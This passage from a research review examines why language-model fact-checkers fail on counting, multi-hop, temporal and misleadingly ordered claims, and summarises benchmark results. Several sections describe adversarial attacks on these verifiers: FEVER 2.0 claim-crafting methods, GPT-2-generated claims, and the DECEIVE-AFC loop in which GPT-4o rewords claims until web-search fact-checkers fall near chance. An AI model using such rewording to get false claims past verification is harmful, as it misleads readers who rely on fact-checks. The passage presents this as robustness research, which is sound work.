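In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ask models to count the identical symbols in a string, which requires no judgement about which items to count. They define a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates strings it counts exactly more than half the time from longer strings it counts exactly less than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Over successive years of releases, the median rose 1.6-fold while the amount of text the models can take in grew about 80-fold. In 77 models that can run with reasoning on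 or off, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens and left the median capacity unchanged.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for fact-checking. Identical symbols are unusually hard to count by taking notes, because a note made partway through can't show which symbol the count had reached. Moonwalkers and universities have names, so a model can list them. Dai and Fan's comparison supports this. Reasoning raised capacity by a median factor of 4.6 on a task where the model tracks objects that swap places and can write down the current state after each swap.

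Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested lists of distinct words, which are closer to a list of people. Seven open-weight models, most of them from 2024, had to give the length of lists of 3 to 15 items without writing out any steps. The models made different kinds of errors. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model always counted ten common words correctly but got eleven right only 5% of the time, usually answering 12. Llama 3.1 tended to count too few. When a model was wrong, a simple statistical readout of its internal state could still recover the true number 85% to 96% of the time, so the error usually arose late, as the model produced its answer. Asking for the items to be written out first nearly eliminated the errors in the three models tested this way.

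Writing out a short list of named things is likely to fix wrong totals, but it won't help if the list has to be pulled out of long documents and some items are missed. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real documents of up to about 256,000 tokens. Models averaged over 80 out of 100 on finding and ordering passages, and 57.72 on grouping and counting material from across a document. The two scores use different marking schemes, so the gap isn't exact. In a cleaner comparison, models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that need the whole document than on questions that depend on one part of it. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

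Language models can make false general statements about a table even when they are given all fifteen of its rows. Eida and colleagues asked four open-weight models to write sentences about 100 such tables using "all", "most", "no" and similar words, then checked the sentences with programs. Everything that Llama 3.1 8B mentioned was in the table, but only 48.7% of its statements were true. For both of OpenAI's open-weight models, more than 90% were true. A fact-checker that tests only whether the names and values in a claim appear in the evidence would pass many false claims.

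Small errors add up as the list grows. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern when models count words in Wikipedia paragraphs. GPT-4o's score fell from 1.00 for one word in a short paragraph to 0.30 for six words in a longer one. If a model judges each member of a list correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n members right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per member, the probability is about 61% for 50 members and 13% for 200.

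How much these errors matter depends on the claim. With twelve moonwalkers and a threshold of 10, a checker can miss one and still reach the right verdict. With Harvard's eight presidents and a threshold of 5, it can miss two. "Exactly 12" allows no net error in the count. For claims with "all", "no", "only", "first" or "last", a checker can misjudge dozens of ordinary members without changing the verdict, but missing the single exception makes the verdict wrong.

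A fact-checker also has to find the members of a set before it can count them, and most of these tests leave out that step. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces the errors of a verification system that searches for its own evidence. When the system ran over the full document stores, 68 of 90 errors occurred because some of the reference evidence never reached the step that gives the verdict.

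## Claims whose evidence lies on several linked pages

A claim that depends on only two facts can be hard to check if one of them is on a page the claim doesn't mention. Columbia's team wrote such claims for FEVER 2.0 by taking ordinary FEVER claims and adding a detail from a linked page. The eight systems in the contest rarely returned the right label together with the evidence from both pages.

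### Adding a second page to a claim

Hidey and colleagues, the Columbia team, explain the method with the claim "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film", which a single Wikipedia page can support. That page also mentions the director, Shane Black, who has his own page, so they added the phrase "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". A checker now has to find on the film's page that Black directed it, then check the description against Black's page.

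Black is American, so the longer claim is false. Hidey and colleagues don't give its label. FEVER's annotators could not treat one nationality as ruling out another, as with Shakira, so a strict annotator might label the claim "not enough information" rather than "refuted".

Another of their claims, which they label "supported", is "Goosebumps was directed by Rob Letterman the person who co-wrote Shark Tale". It also needs evidence from two pages, but that evidence is easier to find because the claim includes the title of the second page, Letterman's name.

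The team used a program to write a different kind of claim, the conjunction, by joining two FEVER claims about the same subject with "and". The label of the new claim follows from the labels of its parts:

- "supported" if both parts are supported
- "refuted" if at least one part is refuted
- "not enough information" in all other cases

A claim that joins two facts with "and" is refuted if either part is refuted, but supported only if both parts are. For "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author", her page shows that she was an author but doesn't mention New York, so the right answer is "not enough information". Both parts concern the same page, so conjunctions mainly test whether a model can combine facts.

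In a third attack, the team added a detail that Wikipedia has no evidence for. They suggest adding "born in Seattle" to the claim that the musician Duff McKagan is an American citizen. The detail may well be true, but the label changes to "not enough information" because nothing in the permitted text confirms it.

### Claims that a language model wrote from two pages

The top-ranked attack in the contest came from TMLab, a team at Samsung's research centre in Poland. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) describe their model, GEM (Generative Enhanced Model), in *TMLab*. GEM is a version of GPT-2 that continues a passage, as GPT-2 does, but also takes a list of words to use in the next sentence. The team trained it on openings of Wikipedia articles, each paired with 20% to 60% of the words of the next sentence and sometimes a few unrelated words. The model learned to write that sentence and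 the ones after it.

To produce a claim, a program picked a random page and a second page linked near the start of the first. It gave GEM a mixture of sentences from both pages and a list of words from the second page's second sentence. GEM then wrote a sentence beginning with the first page's title. For example, given sentences from the pages on Remmina, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and on Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), GEM wrote that Remmina is "a standalone RDP client for Windows" that has to run on a Linux system.

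A checker may not need both pages to judge a claim that combines information from two. In the claim about Remmina, the program's own page describes it as software for POSIX systems, which include Linux, and that is already evidence against the part about Windows.

Two linguists labelled 72.6% of GEM's claims as refuted, 13.7% as lacking enough information and only 4.3% as supported. The rest contained language errors. When labelling separately, the linguists had agreed on only 58.5% of the claims. TMLab submitted 104 of GEM's claims and added 51 handwritten ones, partly because so few of GEM's were supported.

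### What the attacks did to the 2019 systems

Thorne and colleagues averaged the results of the eight systems over the claims that annotators had accepted:

| Attack | Accepted claims | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 130 | 51.64 | 31.54 |
| Conjunction | 50 | 42.50 | 38.25 |
| Unverifiable phrase | 20 | 55.63 | 55.63 |
| GEM | 44 | 40.63 | 38.07 |

The systems labelled about half of the multi-hop claims correctly, but their accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when they also had to provide the required evidence. The drop was only about four points for conjunctions, whose evidence is on one page. There was no drop for unverifiable phrases, because the label "not enough information" needs no evidence.

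The multi-hop score of 31.54% also overstates the systems' ability, because it includes claims without enough information, which need no evidence. Hidey and colleagues report potency by label for all 287 multi-hop claims in their dataset. It was 88% on supported claims, 93% on refuted claims and 50% on those without enough information, so the systems' FEVER scores were about 12%, 7% and 50%. Nearly three-quarters of their credit came from the claims that need no evidence.

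GEM's accepted claims had a raw potency of about 62%, lower than the 68% for multi-hop claims. Niewiński and colleagues report 78.80% for TMLab's whole entry. The entry's other claims therefore probably contributed a good deal to its first place. They included handwritten ones with double negation, comparisons and wording borrowed from unrelated pages.

Multi-hop claims require what the organisers call "composition of knowledge", but a system can't combine facts it hasn't found. Columbia's original system retrieved the evidence for only 29.07% of the multi-hop claims in the half of the data released for the fix phase.

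Conjunctions are better evidence of trouble with composition. The same system retrieved the evidence for 92% of them but labeled only 16.95% correctly. It may have found support for one part and treated the whole claim as supported. None of Columbia's conjunctions has the label "supported", so this mistake would always have produced a wrong label.

### Why search misses the second page

As an earlier table showed, Hidey and Diab's 2018 system found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, but for only 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed more. If it found every sentence independently and as easily as the one in a single-sentence claim, the figures would be about 74% (0.86²) for two sentences and 64% (0.86³) for three. The additional sentences must therefore be much harder to find. If the system found the easier sentence of a pair 86% of the time, it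 found the other in only about a fifth of those cases.

Most of that loss came from finding pages, where the success rate fell from 93% for claims that need one evidence sentence to 26% for claims that need two. In FEVER as a whole, about 28% of the claims that need several sentences need only one page. A system that found that page 93% of the time, but never found both pages when a claim needed two, would score 26%. This match suggests that the system hardly ever found both pages, though it is partly luck because the 28% also covers claims that need three or more sentences.

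This is partly because Hidey and Diab's program ranked pages by comparing the claim with each page's title and opening sentences. Adding the title comparison raised the share of claims whose pages reached the top five from 82.7% to 90.7%. A title match is a strong clue when the claim contains the title, but it doesn't help find a page like Shane Black's, whose title is missing from the claim.

Black is an example of a bridge entity, the person, place or thing that connects one fact to the next. *HoVer*, a dataset described below, has many claims that leave this link unnamed. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) reproduces one that begins "This director is known for his work on Miss Potter." It goes on to say that the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences presents the award for which he was nominated for *Babe*. Checking it takes three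 pages:

1. The page on *Miss Potter* gives the director's name, Chris Noonan.
2. Noonan's page gives the award he was nominated for, the Academy Award for Best Director.
3. The page on that award shows who presents it.

The claim doesn't mention Chris Noonan, so a system that searches once, using the claim's words, may find *Miss Potter* and *Babe* but can't look up the director's page by name. It has to get his name from one of the films' pages and search again. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) found that one system did best on claims needing two, three or four pages when it took as many search steps as there were pages. A later section covers searching in steps.

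A claim can also include a name that leads to the wrong page. Hidey and colleagues wrote the claim "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant", using the real name of the singer Lana Del Rey. The page on honeymoons misled Columbia's original system.

### HoVer's chains of two, three and four pages

Hidey and colleagues wrote a few hundred multi-hop claims. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains 26,171 claims that need evidence from up to four pages. Workers first rewrote questions and answers from HotpotQA, an earlier dataset whose questions need two Wikipedia pages, as claims. In some of the claims, they then replaced a name with a description taken from another page.

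One claim was about Patrick Carpentier driving a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. The three-page version replaced his name with "Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" (CART was another racing series). A four-page version replaced "Ford Fusion" with a description of it as the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives. Each replacement adds a page to the evidence and removes a useful search term from the claim.

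Jiang and colleagues tested a simple search that ranks pages by the words and word pairs they share with the claim. They also tested a verdict model, built on the language model BERT, with all the evidence supplied:

| Pages needed | All pages in first 5 results (%) | All pages in first 100 results (%) | Right verdict with evidence supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.10 | 80.02 | 79.8 |
| 3 | 9.97 | 39.18 | 83.5 |
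| 4 | 0.38 | 15.59 | 78.6 |

The figures fall much faster than they would if every page were equally easy to find. In that case, the 80.02% for two pages would imply about 72% for three and 64% for four. The verdict model's accuracy hardly changed with the number of pages, so in this experiment longer chains mainly made the search harder. A later section examines the mistakes models make even when they have all the evidence.

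The best complete system returned the right label and a correct sentence from every page for 14.9% of claims, while people managed 81% on a sample of 100. Label accuracy alone was much higher, at 73.7% for a system working from the evidence it had found, but a model that saw only the claims reached 63.7%.

HoVer has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", because its annotators could not reliably tell "refuted" from "not enough information". When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the originals. Merging the two categories raised this to 90%. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. Evidence that he made a film with an English director that year doesn't refute the claim, because he could also have made one with an American director.

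### Newer systems on longer chains

*EX-FEVER* (2023), which followed HoVer, has more than 60,000 claims that each need evidence from two or three pages, and it restored the third label. Its best search method returned exactly the right pages for 43.3% of claims. Without any documents, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 labelled 45.78% of claims correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing.

Recent systems built on language models still do worse on HoVer as chains get longer. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that searches Wikipedia for up to three names from the claim, condenses what it finds and rechecks low-confidence verdicts. Its macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels, was 69.33 on claims that need two pages, 63.98 on three and 60.95 on four. Guessing would score about 50. None of the eleven other methods listed in the paper did better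 on three or four pages, but the best on two pages scored 71.82. The system scored slightly lower with a newer model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the claim begins "The actor who starred in East/West was also a director." A search for "East/West" returned East End Park in Leeds and East Vancouver, but the condensed evidence still named the actor, Oleg Menshikov, possibly because the language model had learned who starred in the film from its training data. This can make up for a failed search when the person is well known, but it would fail for anyone absent from the training data.

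On the same dataset, *Trification* (2025) reports a drop of 8.71 points from two pages to three and 0.19 from three to four. Both systems are therefore well short of reliable at three pages, but the effect of a fourth page differs between them.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform, because researchers tend to test fact-checking methods on older or smaller models. *ReflectFact* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini for HoVer and EX-FEVER, and *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

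The best evidence on frontier models comes from tests that use multi-hop questions, which resemble multi-hop claims but don't require a verdict. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered every question that needed two linked look-ups when the evidence was easy to reach. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell to 92.6% at three look-ups, 76.5% at four and 66.7% at five. There were only 21 attempts at five look-ups, and some questions may have been answerable with fewer look-ups than intended. Another model did slightly better at five than at four. In *VAKRA* (2026), which tests chains of software tool calls, every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew.

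The strongest models can therefore probably handle claims whose evidence spans two linked pages. Search has also improved. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a method that searches repeatedly, and its first ten results include 96.20% of the passages needed to answer HotpotQA's questions.

Unnamed bridge entities still need special handling. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), an automatic process rewrote the instructions for a model that searches Wikipedia for evidence on hard HoVer claims. The original instructions only asked for a follow-up query. The rewritten ones tell the model to work out who a phrase such as "the drummer" or "the director" refers to and search for that person's page.

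If the search misses a page, the verifier should answer "not enough information", but whether it does can depend on its training. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) took HoVer claims and removed the evidence for one hop. A verifier that had learned "not enough information" from examples with only a placeholder for evidence never gave that answer, and it labelled 43.1% of the claims "supported". After training on examples with a missing hop, it gave the correct answer for 75.6% and wrongly supported 9.7%. The gap is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because no person checked that the claims were undecidable without the missing evidence. Columbia's unverifiable phrases can also lead a verifier to support a claim without enough evidence.

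### Rewording claims against systems that search the web

Newer fact-checking systems search the open web and use a language model to interpret the claim, write the queries and weigh the results. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could mislead such systems just by rewording claims, without seeing how they work or planting false evidence.

Their attack runs in a loop of at most ten rounds. GPT-4o rewrites a claim and sends it to a stand-in fact-checker, GPT-4o-search-preview, which returns a verdict with reasons. Another GPT-4o agent compares these with the response to the original claim, and a planning component decides whether to stop, refine the wording or try a different approach.

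Some rewordings interfere with search by using rare synonyms, describing people instead of naming them, or spreading keywords across several clauses. Others make the reasoning harder, for instance by using double negatives or adding irrelevant true statements. The attack can also turn a simple claim into a multi-hop one by replacing a name with an indirect description, much as HoVer's workers did by hand.

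Ou and colleagues required each rewording to keep the original meaning. During the loop, a program checked that the two versions were similar and that each followed from the other. The final evaluation used a looser standard, and people reviewed the claims that met only that standard.

The test used 1,642 real-world claims, 817 true and 825 false, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Ou and colleagues developed the rewordings against the stand-in system and then tried them on three others. For comparison, they also made four kinds of character-level edits from Mamta and Cocarascu, such as swapping letters.

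| System | Accuracy on original claims (%) | After the most damaging character edit (%) | After DECEIVE-AFC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 90.5 | not reported | 57.4 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 70.6 | 53.7 |
| HiSS | 77.5 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 55.2 | 51.1 |

DEFAME and LEMMA performed close to chance. The attack worked on systems that were not used to produce the rewordings, so it does not depend on the quirks of one model.

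Checking during the loop that rewordings kept the claim's meaning raised the share of valid attacks from 23.1% to 36.6%. Without the check, the rewordings changed slightly more of the stand-in's verdicts (43.3% compared with 42.1%), but many of these apparent successes came from claims whose meaning had changed, as in Cen and colleagues' study.

Ou and colleagues don't report results for each kind of rewording, so we don't know how much of the fall in accuracy came from turning simple claims into chains. They explain that the stand-in's accuracy starts high because it can often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. A heavily reworded claim may no longer lead to that article, in which case part of the fall reflects the loss of a ready-made answer. Repeating the test on claims that no fact-checker has yet covered would show how much rewording lowers accuracy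 when there is no such answer to find.

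## Claims that compare the dates of linked events

Some multi-hop claims link two facts and also relate them in time. A checker has to find both facts, as with any multi-hop claim, then find and compare their dates. Columbia's team wrote 55 such claims for FEVER 2.0, and the eight systems almost never gave the right label with the right evidence. The team also wrote claims about the date of a single event, which show how the systems handled dates when the evidence was easy to find.

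### One event with its date reworded

For the single-event attack, a program by Hidey and colleagues found FEVER claims containing "in" followed by a date and made seven new versions of each. Some versions require arithmetic, such as "4 years before 2005" in place of "in 2001". Others give a range ("before 2008") or put the date into words ("in the first decade of the 21st century").

Rewording a date in this way can turn a false claim into a true one. If a film came out in 2005, the claim that it came out in 2009 is false, but the claim that it came out before 2010 is true. The original claim's label therefore can't be copied to the new one. One of the team's examples says that *Artpop* was Lady Gaga's second consecutive number-one record in the United States "before 2010", where the original had "in 2009". Both versions are false. The evidence is a sentence saying that she began planning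 the album in 2011, so a checker has to infer that an album can't top the charts before it is planned.

Thorne and colleagues report an average FEVER score of 27.53% on the 94 claims of this kind that annotators accepted. Label accuracy was 34.18%, about the same as guessing at random among three labels. Half of the 258 claims in Hidey and colleagues' full set are labelled "refuted", so a system that always answered "refuted" would probably have got more labels right.

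Columbia's original system often found the right sentence but failed to relate its date to the one in the claim. On the half of the data released for the fix phase, it found the evidence for 79.59% of the claims that needed any, but labelled only 30.99% of the claims correctly. The repaired system, which has rules for comparing dates, found the evidence for the same share and labelled 53.52% correctly.

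### Did Harrison live to see Indiana become a state?

To write claims about two linked events, Hidey and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences of the form "was the A of Y", where Y links to another page. They then looked at the dates on both pages and wrote a claim about how they relate. One claim, which they label "supported", says of the Indiana Territory that its first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state." Checking it takes five steps, and each can go wrong:

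1. Identify the first governor. He was William Henry Harrison, later a US president. The claim doesn't name him, so a system may miss his page.
2. Find when Indiana became a state, which was 1816. The territory has other dates that a system could pick up by mistake, such as 1800, when it was created.
3. Find when Harrison died, which was 1841. Biographies usually open with the dates of birth and death together. A system that took 1773, the year of his birth, would conclude that the claim is false.
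4. Interpret "lived long enough to see". It means that Harrison died after Indiana became a state. The phrase contains no "before" or "after", and it doesn't require him to have been in Indiana at the time.
5. Compare the years. Harrison died 25 years after statehood, so the claim is supported.

Written as a rule, the claim is true if

year of Harrison's death > year of Indiana's statehood

If the two years were the same, a checker would need the exact days. A system that used 1800 instead of 1816 would still answer "supported", so a correct label doesn't show that every step was right.

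A checker doesn't need the year of Harrison's death either. He became president in 1841, so a sentence about his presidency is enough to show that he was alive long after 1816. Similarly, a checker could decide the Nerva claim from the size of the province, without knowing the size of the town.

The inference is deductive and combines facts from two pages, so "composition of knowledge" describes it well. But the checker can't reach a verdict from those facts until it has worked out what the claim's wording implies about the order of the events.

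### Two successes in 24 claims

Thorne and colleagues report a FEVER score of 8.33% on the 24 accepted claims, which means that systems succeeded on two claims each on average. Label accuracy averaged 24.48%, with a spread of about 17 points between systems.

Both figures are far below the 31.54% and 51.64% for multi-hop claims without a date comparison. Part of the gap comes from the mix of labels. About a third of the ordinary multi-hop claims are labelled "not enough information" and so need no evidence, compared with four of the 55 temporal claims. On supported claims alone, the FEVER score was about 12% for ordinary multi-hop claims and 2% for temporal ones. Adding a date comparison therefore seems to make multi-hop claims harder to verify, though the effect is smaller than the gap in overall scores.

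Hidey and colleagues report the same results as potency, which was 98% on both supported and refuted claims. It was 29% on the four claims without enough information, so those four probably account for most of the systems' successes.

With only 24 claims, one more correct answer raises a system's score by about four points. If the claims are treated as a random sample, two successes in 24 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%. The figure for refuted claims rests on five claims, each attempted by eight systems, and a potency of 98% corresponds to one success in those 40 attempts.

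The labels are also unbalanced, with 46 of the 55 claims supported. A program that always answered "supported" would get 84% of the labels right. The 2019 systems clearly didn't do this, since they got only about a quarter right. But a newer model could score well on these claims by favoring that label, and five refuted claims are too few to reveal this bias. A better set would include a false counterpart for each true claim, for example one about a governor who died before his territory became a state.

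Some of the claims can be checked without dates. One published example is "Lisa Murkowski's father resigned from the Senate after serving as Senator." Nobody can resign from the Senate without having served in it, so the order of events follows from the meaning of the words. The only fact to check is that he resigned, which is on his daughter's page.

### Bobby Orr and the 1976 Canada Cup

Since these claims need evidence from two pages, poor search could explain most of the failures. Columbia's original system found complete evidence for 10.34% of the temporal multi-hop claims in the fix-phase data, and the repaired system found it for 13.79%. These percentages match three and four claims out of 29.

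However, the repaired system's FEVER score on these claims was 0.0%, so it must have given the wrong label to every claim whose evidence it had found. One such claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey competition, "was born before the tournament was first held." The system retrieved the pages on the tournament and on Bobby Orr, the player in question, even though the claim doesn't name him. Hidey and colleagues explain that it couldn't then determine that Orr's birth year, 1948, came before 1976.

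The claim is about when the tournament was first held, so the checker needs to know that the 1976 tournament was the first. Orr's award as best player shows only that he was born before the edition at which he won it. If the Canada Cup had begun in 1940 and Orr had won the award at a later edition, the claim would be false.

The team's date rules compare a date in the claim with a date in the evidence. They don't help here because the claim contains no birth date, and 1976 appears in it only as part of a name.

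Four claims are too few to estimate how often a 2019 system would fail when given both pages, but they show that better search alone would not have been enough for this system.

### How well newer models put events in order

Newer language models are much better at comparing dates. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested models on twentieth-century events without giving them any documents. They used only events whose year the model had given correctly, so ordering errors couldn't come from missing knowledge. GPT-4.1 put two events in the right order in all 20 trials. It got the whole order right 45% of the time with five events and 10% of the time with ten.

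Reasoning before answering removed the problem in a similar test on US presidents. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking ordered every list correctly, including one of 43 names. With little or no reasoning, both models performed much like GPT-4.1.

Another of their tests is close to the Harrison claim. They asked GPT-4.1 whether two, three or four presidents had all been alive at the same time. The answer is yes if the last of them to be born was born before the first of them died:

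latest birth year ≤ earliest death year

In batches with equal numbers of true and false cases, GPT-4.1 was right about 93% to 95% of the time for pairs of presidents and 85% to 88% for groups of four. It wrongly answered "no" more often than "yes". In batches where all four presidents had overlapped, it recognised this only 62% to 66% of the time. A wrong "no" would cause a true claim about Harrison to be marked as refuted. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman didn't run this test on the reasoning models.

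A model may also answer before it has compared the dates. When asked whether Rutherford B. Hayes could have exchanged a letter with Dwight D. Eisenhower, GPT-4.1 first answered that the two could not have met. It then gave the overlap in their lifetimes, 1890 to 1893, and changed its answer to possible but implausible. The question could be read as being about dates or about likelihood. The phrase "lived long enough to see" is similarly ambiguous, so a checker has to decide what it requires.

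When the text supplies the dates, strong models order a few events almost perfectly. Li, Feng and colleagues gave eight models questions about real Chinese court cases (*LexKairos*, 2026). Without its thinking mode, GPT-5.4 correctly ordered four events from a case 98.40% of the time and calculated the number of days between two events 98.18% of the time.

The same model did much worse when it had to decide from dates whether a legal right had expired, answering 59.44% of 180 questions correctly, or 69.44% with thinking on. Gemini-3-Flash did better without thinking (77.22%) than with it (74.44%). A model answering these questions must know the relevant time limit and which event starts it, so the errors could come from gaps in legal knowledge as well as faulty reasoning. The arithmetic was clearly not the hard part, and in the Harrison claim, too, subtracting or comparing years is easy once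 a checker knows which years to use.

Documents don't always give dates, however. A story may describe an interview and then say that an application "had actually been shortlisted in July", before the interview took place. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote and annotated 360 passages that mostly place events relative to one another. They asked five models to fill in a grid with the relation between every pair of events, choosing from 13 relations that cover every way two periods can be arranged, such as one coming before another, overlapping it or falling within it.

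The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45.2% of the pairs right, compared with 60.7% for always answering "before". Most of the shortfall came from formatting. The model often wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row of the grid, and the scoring program then discarded the whole row. With more lenient scoring, the model matched the "before" strategy. Under the stricter scoring, it was right on 75.3% of the pairs it answered, and on 82.3% in passages with at most 15 events.

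The models still struggled with overlapping events and with flashbacks, where the text mentions the later event first. Flashbacks matter for fact-checking because encyclopedia and news articles may also report events out of order. But a claim usually compares two events, while a typical passage in this test has 17, and most of the five models are lighter versions built for speed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models would handle one comparison.

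### Real claims about figures over time

Politicians' claims about time often also involve quantities, such as how far emissions have fallen since a given year. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) contains 304 such claims from 41 fact-checking organisations. The evidence comes from 400 time series, each recording one quantity over the years, such as countries' emissions or the size of their economies. A series has about 11,000 entries on average because it covers many countries.

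In their baseline system, a language model reads the titles and descriptions of the series and picks the relevant ones. It then chooses the years and countries to look at, receives those figures and gives a verdict. In addition to the three usual labels, there is a fourth for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. An updated version of the study lists results for these models on 280 claims:

| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Evidence score (out of 100) |
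|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.57 | 54.10 | 27.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.86 | 52.63 | 25.83 |
| Mistral Large | 62.14 | 48.06 | 20.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.36 | 39.61 | 15.41 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.29 | 42.31 | 11.03 |
| Ministral 3B | 49.29 | 38.60 | 11.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.21 | 24.46 | 3.19 |

The top three models are within two claims of one another in label accuracy. Their accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 53.95% of all claims are labelled "refuted" and a program that always gave that answer would do about as well as Ministral 8B. Macro-F1, on which such a program would score poorly, separates the models better. Llama 3.1 8B scored low partly because it selected so many data series that 42.5% of its attempts exceeded its input limit.

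The evidence score multiplies a measure of how well the model chose the series by the overlap between the years it chose and those the annotators chose. The best model scored under 28, so choosing the evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

Strong and Vlachos give an example in which the choice of years decides the verdict. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, made a claim about the country's emissions and economic growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro started its comparison in 1990, a common baseline for climate claims, but ended it in 2019 and found support for the claim. The annotators ended it in 2020, as the fact-checking article had, because Johnson's figures were out of date and ignored the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaving out 2020 led the model to the wrong verdict, but its choice of years would still score about 97% for overlap, because it covers 30 of the annotators'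 31 years.

The annotators who chose the years could read the original fact-checking article, while the models had only the claim and the data. Professional fact-checkers often pick a starting year for reasons outside the data, such as 2005 because of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change or 2016 because of the Paris Agreement. A model may therefore choose a reasonable period and still disagree with the annotators.

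The results don't show how much of the error comes from handling dates, because Strong and Vlachos didn't test the models on the series and years that the annotators chose. That test would separate errors in choosing the period from errors in calculating with the figures. The strongest models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better at both.

### True events in a misleading order

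A text can mislead about when events happened even if they all took place. In *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a story about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. According to the story, Adam Schiff, then a US congressman, gave his account of the call before the White House released its memorandum of it. Both events happened, but the White House released the memorandum a day before Schiff gave his account.

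A fact-checker that verifies the story's two events separately will find support for both and may accept the whole story as true. Wang and colleagues call this the "evidence coherence trap". Any system that breaks a claim into parts runs this risk, because it can lose the order of the events.

The ChronoFake dataset tests whether detectors can spot true events placed in a false order. It contains 30,706 articles generated from dated events in Wikipedia. About a third put true events in a false order. The rest are true, and half of those use flashbacks, so a detector can't succeed by marking every article that jumps back in time as false. The detector introduced with ChronoFake compares the order an article asserts with the order in the evidence. It reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the best of twelve other methods.

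About 67% of the articles are true, so several of the methods that scored between 66% and 70% did no better than a program that calls every article true. The runner-up, DRES, is more puzzling because it reads only the article, not the evidence. Some articles probably contain contradictions that can be spotted without checking Wikipedia. One says that the post office in Ebor, an Australian village, closed in 1869, reopened in 1910 and first opened after that. The Schiff story has no such contradiction, because either order of events is plausible.

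Wang and colleagues' detector also depended heavily on seeing articles of this kind in training. When they trained it on two ordinary collections of fake news and tested it on ChronoFake, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, barely above what it would get by labeling every article true. They didn't ask a frontier model to judge the articles directly, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would misclassify them.

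Search engines are unlikely to detect a false order of events on their own. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (Eirew, Avisar and colleagues, 2026) uses queries that list several events in sequence, such as a storm, then road damage, then aid delivery. The task was to find disaster reports in which the events happened in that order. On 50 test queries, a plain word-matching search placed 77% of the right reports in its first 50 results, compared with 65% for the best search model that compares meanings. Telling a model to take order into account did not reliably help.

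A method that enforces the order of events did help. A language model sorts each report's sentences by when their events happened, and a program then matches the query's events to those sentences without going back to an earlier one. This method scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the same matching without the order rule, on a measure that equals 1 when a correct report always ranks first.

Eirew and colleagues count a report as irrelevant if it contradicts the order of events in the query, but a fact-checker needs such reports to refute a claim. A search that ignores order will find both reports that support the claim and reports that contradict it, which is useful as long as the step that gives the verdict compares the dates.

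## False claims accepted although the evidence is in hand

The story about Adam Schiff could fool a fact-checker because both of its events happened and only their order was wrong. Claims without dates can mislead in the same way. If the evidence supports one part of a claim and contradicts another, a fact-checker that stops after the supported part will accept the claim, even though it has the evidence to refute it.

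In one example, a breast cancer trial was open only to Japanese women with an invasive, HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim was that women with such a tumour could enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The tumour details in the claim are correct, and a reader would naturally check them first.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 583 false claims of this kind. (Muxin Liu, the first author, is not the Liu who led the 2025 survey of attacks.) The models were given the evidence, so a failed search could not explain their mistakes.

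### Checking every part or only the most prominent one

Suppose a claim c makes several assertions, c₁ to cₙ, and E is the evidence. The strict procedure is:

accept c if, for every cᵢ, some set of facts in E establishes cᵢ; otherwise reject c

Liu and colleagues use the term closed-world assumption for the rule that any unsupported assertion counts against a claim. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a checker accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it.

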